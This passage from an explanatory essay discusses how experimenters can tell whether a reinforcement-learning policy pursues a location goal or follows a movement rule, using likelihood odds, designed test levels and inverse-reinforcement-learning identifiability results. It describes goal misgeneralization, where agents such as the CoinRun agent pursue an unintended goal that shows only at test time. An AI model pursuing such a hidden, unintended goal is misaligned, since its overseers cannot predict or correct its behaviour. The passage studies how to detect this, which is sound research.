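Levels on which the two explanations make the same prediction can't distinguish them. If both predict that the character reaches the end in 95% of ordinary levels, each success multiplies the odds between them by 0.95/0.95 and each failure by 0.05/0.05. Both ratios equal 1, so the odds stay the same however many levels are run.

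A tiny difference between the predictions helps little. Suppose the location goal predicts 95%, the rule predicts 94%, and the policy does have the location goal. Reaching 23,000 to 1 would then take about 10,700 levels on average, compared with seven or eight levels for pockets with the rates above. Even after 10,700 levels, the one-point difference could come from slightly better jumping rather than from a goal.

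The calculation assumes that the two rates are correct. If the experimenter knows only that the rate is between 0 and 100% for a location goal and between 0 and 20% for the rule, with all values in each range equally likely, seven escapes in ten favor the location goal by about 850 to 1, which is still strong evidence, though much weaker than 23,000 to 1.

It also assumes that the ten results are independent. Ten runs in the same pocket aren't, because a policy might misread that ledge every time or find the exit through a quirk of the layout. Single runs in ten pockets of different shapes are closer to independent.

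### When the policy escapes about half the time

Some policies may both pursue a location and follow a movement rule. Rats that repeated their old turn still retained what they had learned about the food's location, and the maze network goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. If a policy escapes from 45% of pockets, the formula will still favor one explanation, even though neither predicted that rate.

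Running the policy ten times in each of many pockets would show whether its mixture of tendencies differs between pockets. If it has a 45% chance of escape in every pocket, about 95% of the pockets will have between two and seven escapes. If it nearly always fails in half of the pockets and escapes 90% of the time in the rest, most pockets will have either no escapes or at least eight. The second pattern suggests that some feature of the pocket determines which tendency the policy follows, and the experimenter can look for that feature by varying the depth of the pocket, the height of the ledge or the distance to the end wall.

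The mixture may also change during training, as it did in the cross-maze. This change is easier to study in a network than in a rat, because the experimenter can save copies of the network throughout training and test each one without affecting the others.

### Can't a rule always have one more exception?

After seven escapes, a defender of the movement rule could add an exception, such as "if there is a wall ahead and a ledge overhead, go left and jump". The new rule fits all the results, and it isn't absurd, since the CoinRun agent already seems to make exceptions for monsters.

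*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a small decision tree that learned to cross a grid with lava to a goal that was always in the top-right corner. The rule couldn't be inferred from the agent's destination, but a person can read it directly from the tree. The agent kept an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and avoided stepping into lava. This worked in the training level, but the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava.

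This agent was neither seeking the corner nor following a rule to go up and right, though an observer who saw only the training runs might have guessed either. Seven escapes are strong evidence against the rightward rule in the table, but they don't rule out every movement rule, because wall followers also get out of many pockets.

One remedy is to write down the amended rule and test it on levels that played no part in devising it. A good choice would be a sealed pocket, which looks like the original except that a tall wall stands on top of the ledge at column 5, so a character that backs out can get no farther right than column 4. A planner should now stay at x, the farthest point right that it can reach. A character that has the ledge exception or follows walls should back out anyway. To pass both versions, a character must respond to where the route leads, not just to the ledge.

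The experimenter should also penalize exceptions when comparing likelihoods. Suppose the movement rule's defender could have added any of 1,000 equally plausible exceptions, and only one fits the results. The rule with that exception started with a thousandth of the prior probability given to movement rules in general. If the two general explanations started out equally probable, the location goal is favored by 1,000 to 1, even if the rule fits the seven escapes equally well.

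A defender of the movement rule could keep adding exceptions until the rule always led to the exit, but by then it would have become a location goal, and the dispute would end without any test having ruled out either explanation.

### Which goals can chosen environments identify?

Amin and Singh (2016) studied a more general version of this problem in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from an agent's behavior the reward that would make that behavior optimal. Many rewards usually fit the behavior in a single environment, so Amin and Singh let the observer choose a series of environments and see the agent's best policy in each.

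In one of their examples, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might value only x, or it might also value another square, y, a little. The observer can find out by adding walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, it also values y, and the observer can estimate roughly how much from the distances. They call this kind of ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, because a better experiment removes it. Langosco and colleagues point out that it can lead to goal misgeneralization when the situations that separate an agent's goal from the intended one appear only at test time.

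If the observer can set the result of every action in every state, it needs very few experiments to estimate the agent's rewards. The observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once, and keeps the preferred state from each pair until only the best one is left. It finds the worst state the same way. For every other state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. With 100 states, about 21 experiments are enough to estimate each reward to within 1% of the full range, and the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

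An experimenter with a maze can usually move only the walls, a case Amin and Singh also simulated on 10-by-10 grids. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 each, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many methods was off by more than 5 points on some square. After 25 random mazes, the error was about 0.97. When a program chose each maze to rule out as many as it could of the rewards that were still possible, the error after 25 mazes was about 0.27, and 16 chosen mazes did as well as 25 random ones. Choosing pockets over ordinary CoinRun levels follows the same principle.

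Some ambiguity remains whatever the observer does. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the agent's behavior, but this hardly matters because it only changes the scale on which reward is measured. A constant reward is a bigger problem here. An agent that values every state equally has no reason to prefer any action, so any behavior is optimal and no experiment can rule this reward out. The method can therefore identify an agent's goal only by assuming that the agent has one.

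The compass rule is a case where that assumption is false. A mouse with this rule leaves square (5,5) for the corner on the open 10-by-10 grid, but stays at (5,5) in the grid with the pocket, although it could still reach the corner. A patient agent would do both only if it valued (5,5) and the corner equally. An experimenter could build a similar pocket around almost any square, and each would require another such equality. Eventually, only a constant reward would fit the mouse's behavior, apart from rewards for a very impatient agent. That would be good evidence that the mouse isn't pursuing a location.

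Real networks also make mistakes, which an exact method could wrongly treat as preferences. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for some randomness in the agent's choices and shows that behavior in different enough environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. This method is better suited to policies that sample their actions, but it also assumes that the agent has a reward.

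*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin, Jiang and Singh, studies a learner that acts for a person in a series of tasks. The learner sees a demonstration whenever its behavior surprises the person, and it tries to keep the number of surprises small. An experimenter could judge explanations of a policy similarly, by counting the new levels where each explanation predicts the wrong behavior, without having to recover a reward.

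Amin and Singh consider rewards that belong to states, such as squares in a grid. If rewards can also belong to actions, pressing right might itself be a policy's goal, and no choice of levels could distinguish that policy from one that follows the simplest rightward rule.
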